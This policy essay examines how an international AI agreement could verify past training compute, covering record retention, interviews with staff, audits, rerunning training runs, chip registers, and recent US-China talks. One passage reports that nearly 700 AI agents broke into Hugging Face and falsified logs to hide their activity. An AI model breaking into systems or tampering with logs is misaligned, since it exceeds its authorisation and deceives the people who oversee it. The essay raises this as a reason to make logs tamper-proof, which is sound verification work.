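Nuclear safeguards agreements and American chemical rules require records to be kept for five years. That would have been too short in South Africa, but it might work better for AI. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then in five years a developer could match a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵). That is below the level at which the draft would monitor training, so by then the old run would hardly matter. But the draft would also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. If the restriction worked, an old run would stay as important as a new one, and five years would again be too short. The retention period could therefore begin when the developer stops using the model and everything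 built from it, instead of when training ends.

Storing copies of a model's weights looks affordable. If a developer keeps 200 copies at 5 terabytes each, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, five years of storage would cost $1.2 million. By comparison, the 2,500 chips needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 40 days would cost about $78 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

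START's exchange of missile test tapes is the best precedent for a copy of records that the declaring side cannot withhold. Iran, by contrast, kept its camera recordings, and the IAEA never saw them.

A developer can't hand its model weights to a rival government as START's members handed over tapes. An agreement could instead divide the records by how sensitive they are. Chip registers, power readings, hashes and summaries of training runs would go to the inspectorate at once, while weights, data and code would stay with the developer. The draft already leaves code and data at the developer's site. Hashes, timestamps and logs held by a third party would show whether anyone had changed a file, and keeping a file abroad would stop the state from withholding it. A developer could still refuse to produce the weights behind a hash, but inspectors would know which weights it was withholding, and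 the agreement could treat the refusal as a breach.

### Original logs and the people who wrote them

South Africa is the best precedent for access to original records and to the staff who wrote them. Inspectors elsewhere had less freedom. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, state representatives sit in on interviews, and in Iraq the government chose which people to name.

AI inspectors would start with better lists of names, because many companies publish them. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, 1,135 in Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 and 199 in the DeepSeek-V3 paper. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail for such a count. A secret project would presumably publish nothing, but one of any size would need experienced people, and inspectors could ask why a known engineer had stopped publishing.

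Large teams also find it hard to keep secrets. If 199 people worked on a concealed run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them would report it would be about 86 percent.

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹ = 0.86

The chance that at least one of them would report it is 86 percent. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, because the government watched them or their families closely, the chance would fall to 18 percent. Protecting witnesses therefore matters at least as much as having a long list of them.

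The draft strongly protects people who come forward. It would void non-disclosure agreements that stop them, provide anonymous channels, and protect their families. Its rule for interviews is weaker because the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and officials in the room could silence a witness. The Convention's rule carries the same risk. An AI agreement could let inspectors speak to staff alone unless the interviewee asks for someone to be present.

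### Correcting the declaration and closing the file

Honest declarations contain errors. The United States revised its own figure for uranium production by 5 percent. A company that miscounted 1 percent of its 100,000 chips would be off by 1,000, more than 60 times the size of the smallest group the draft would have states register.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lenient treatment of corrections worked well with Libya's new government but badly with Assad's. The draft treaty's duty is narrower. A state that discovers a training run over the limit must report it, and halt it if it is still going, but the clause sets no time limit for reporting.

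An AI agreement could let states make any correction without penalty for the first year. After that, a state would avoid a penalty only if it made the correction within, say, 30 days of finding the error and before inspectors asked about it. But a dishonest state could keep 10,000 chips off its register during the first year, train models on them, and declare them on the last day. At the 35 percent output assumed earlier, those chips could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for more than 30 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The amnesty should therefore cover the late declaration but not how the chips were used before it, which the owner would still have to explain.

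A test for closing the file needs agreement in advance, because the inspectors' file on Iraq stayed open until the invasion and Syria's new government could not meet a condition written for its predecessor. South Africa's case went better, because two separate calculations agreed with its declaration. Inspectors could close the file on a data centre's past when:

- the suppliers' sales records match the declared chips, including those that have broken or moved;
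- two separate estimates of the work done, such as one from the operator's job logs and one from electricity use, agree with each other;
- the unexplained compute is less than the smallest run that the parties want to rule out;
- no document or witness contradicts the account.

The third condition is much harder to meet when the limit is low, and few companies will have old records good enough for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

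Inspectors could still close those files on a fixed date, mark them as unresolved, and reopen them if new evidence appeared. Closing them is less risky than closing files on weapons, because a shell hidden in 2020 may still work, while chip time that went unused in 2024 can't be saved for later. Old compute that inspectors can't account for matters only if it produced a model or a method that somebody still has. A government running a secret model on a large scale would also need many chips, which should be under monitoring by then.

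### Which checks can test a claim about the past

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account of how states could check each other's compliance. They say inspectors must confirm both that declared work was what the developer said it was and that nobody did large-scale work without declaring it. They propose six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so these checks would miss many smaller runs.

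The layers differ in how far back they reach. The table adds three other methods, and its last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it does | Can it test claims about the past? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Only from the day the features are working |
| Layer 2: network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Only from installation |
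| Layer 3: power and other sensors | Readings show whether declared work adds up to the total | Only from installation, though old electricity bills offer a rough substitute |
| Layer 4: whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Yes |
| Layer 5: interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Yes |
| Layer 6: national intelligence | Agencies collect evidence of their own | Yes, as far as they collected it at the time |
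| Rerunning declared training | Inspectors repeat parts of a run | Yes, if the developer kept the data, code and copies of the weights |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count the chips | No, only what is there now |
| Response-delay checks | The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be | No, only where the chip is now |

The methods based on people are the only layers that cover activity from before an agreement. They also need the least preparation, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They say that whistleblowing depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are. The first three layers could record current activity for inspectors to check later, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed before then would have to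 rely on witnesses and ordinary business records for its early years.

Rerunning parts of an old training run is the strongest technical check on its records. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what it processes. If a developer forged 5 percent of the short stretches in its training transcript, inspectors who reran 50 stretches chosen at random would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one forged stretch.

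1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

Inspectors would have a 92 percent chance of checking at least one forged stretch. If each stretch were a ten-thousandth of the training run, they would repeat only half a percent of the original computation. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 1,000 chips could do that in about 12 hours.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a forged stretch when they rerun it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem. Rerunning also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. To rule one out, inspectors have to show that the chips were busy with other work, and for old runs they would have only the logs the operator happened to keep.

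Most published plans focus on current activity. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish checks that catch forbidden work while it runs from audits that expose false declarations afterwards. Only three of the eight proposals they compare include rerunning declared work. According to their tables, a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues includes on-site inspectors, cameras, a chip register and cryptographic proof of training, but not reruns or regular reports of compute use. That would leave proof of training, interviews and whistleblowers as the ways to check old claims.

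Scher and Thiergart think states could begin physical inspections at once, while most of the methods they review need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspections as ready for use, but lists their heavy labour needs and lack of continuous monitoring as drawbacks.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Six layers therefore do not make the system six times as strong against every kind of cheating. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a false training record but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheat would hide a data centre. Hidden sites are likely to be the weak point for the period before an agreement.

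### Secrets, private firms, forged logs and refusals

Developers will object that their logs are trade secrets, and they have a stronger case than most chemical companies had. A competitor would learn little from a 1975 plant log but could learn from last year's training record how to build the same model. AI companies also have secrets whose release could endanger security. Baker and colleagues, citing Coe and Vaynman and an earlier study by Baker (2023), say verification methods have had to avoid leaks of that kind and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets.

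Training records become less sensitive with age. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a two-year-old recipe needs nine times as much compute as a current one to reach the same result. An agreement could have developers submit summaries of recent runs and open the full records only after two years, or sooner if inspectors have a specific reason to look. This would delay some checks, but their hashes would already be held abroad, so developers could not rewrite the records undetected.

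Military data centres are harder to check. The draft would give sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but its technical body would also have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want this because the two governments do not trust each other and would insist on reaching their own conclusions. For records of the past, this rule looks like a mistake, because every other member would in effect be handing its records to two powerful competitors instead of a neutral body.

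Private firms hold most of the records, but this is the easiest objection to answer because governments can bind their own companies by law, as the United States does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues add that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. AI companies may fail or merge more often than chemical companies, so a government should have to take over the records of any developer that closes. The governments concerned would first have to pass such laws, which is politically difficult.

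Forged logs are a greater danger than they were in Iraq, because software can now produce years of plausible entries with little effort. The forger may also be an AI agent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If an agent can alter the logs of the company that runs it, a government could submit a false declaration in good faith. AI systems must therefore be unable to tamper with the system that logs their work, and the logs must be compared with records that an agent cannot edit, such as a power company's meter readings.

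A state could also refuse inspection in a crisis, when inspectors need records most. The draft requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. But the call needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. No single member can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each government's own intelligence to make up for this weakness.

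Another clause in the draft handles this better. When inspectors can't get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A state that refused access would then lose the use of its chips, whereas Iran kept its centrifuges when it removed the IAEA's cameras. A government in a crisis might ignore this clause too, but inspectors would still have every record it had already handed over and would know the date it stopped supplying new ones.

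### What governments have agreed so far

No official text yet contains any of these rules. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions declarations, inspections or records. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the two sides had not specified which incidents they would report or what information they would share.

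The experts VOA interviewed expected a system for governments to notify each other of incidents, but no broader agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Such a system could be a modest start on record-keeping. A government that warns another about an attack by a runaway agent will have to answer questions about what the agent did, and it can do so only if the company kept the logs.

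Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which makes an inspection treaty unlikely while he is in office.

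The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a domestic arrangement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The commitments cover how companies train and run their models from now on, and none requires a company to account for past training or to keep its logs for a set period.

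The accord's outside audits come closest to a duty to keep records, since auditors can hardly judge whether a company's controls worked without reading its records. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company's auditor might keep detailed files for years while another's keeps a two-page letter. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on how long records must be kept, without waiting for a law.

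Chip export licences could also be used to start keeping records before a treaty exists. The United States allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would help enforce American rules now and test methods that a later AI agreement could use. Its methods include site visits, video inspections and response-delay checks. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request is at most 1,000 kilometres from the sender. Each check shows only where a chip is at that moment. If a licence also required the buyer and seller to save the results with the chips' serial numbers, they would have several years of location records by the time any treaty required them.
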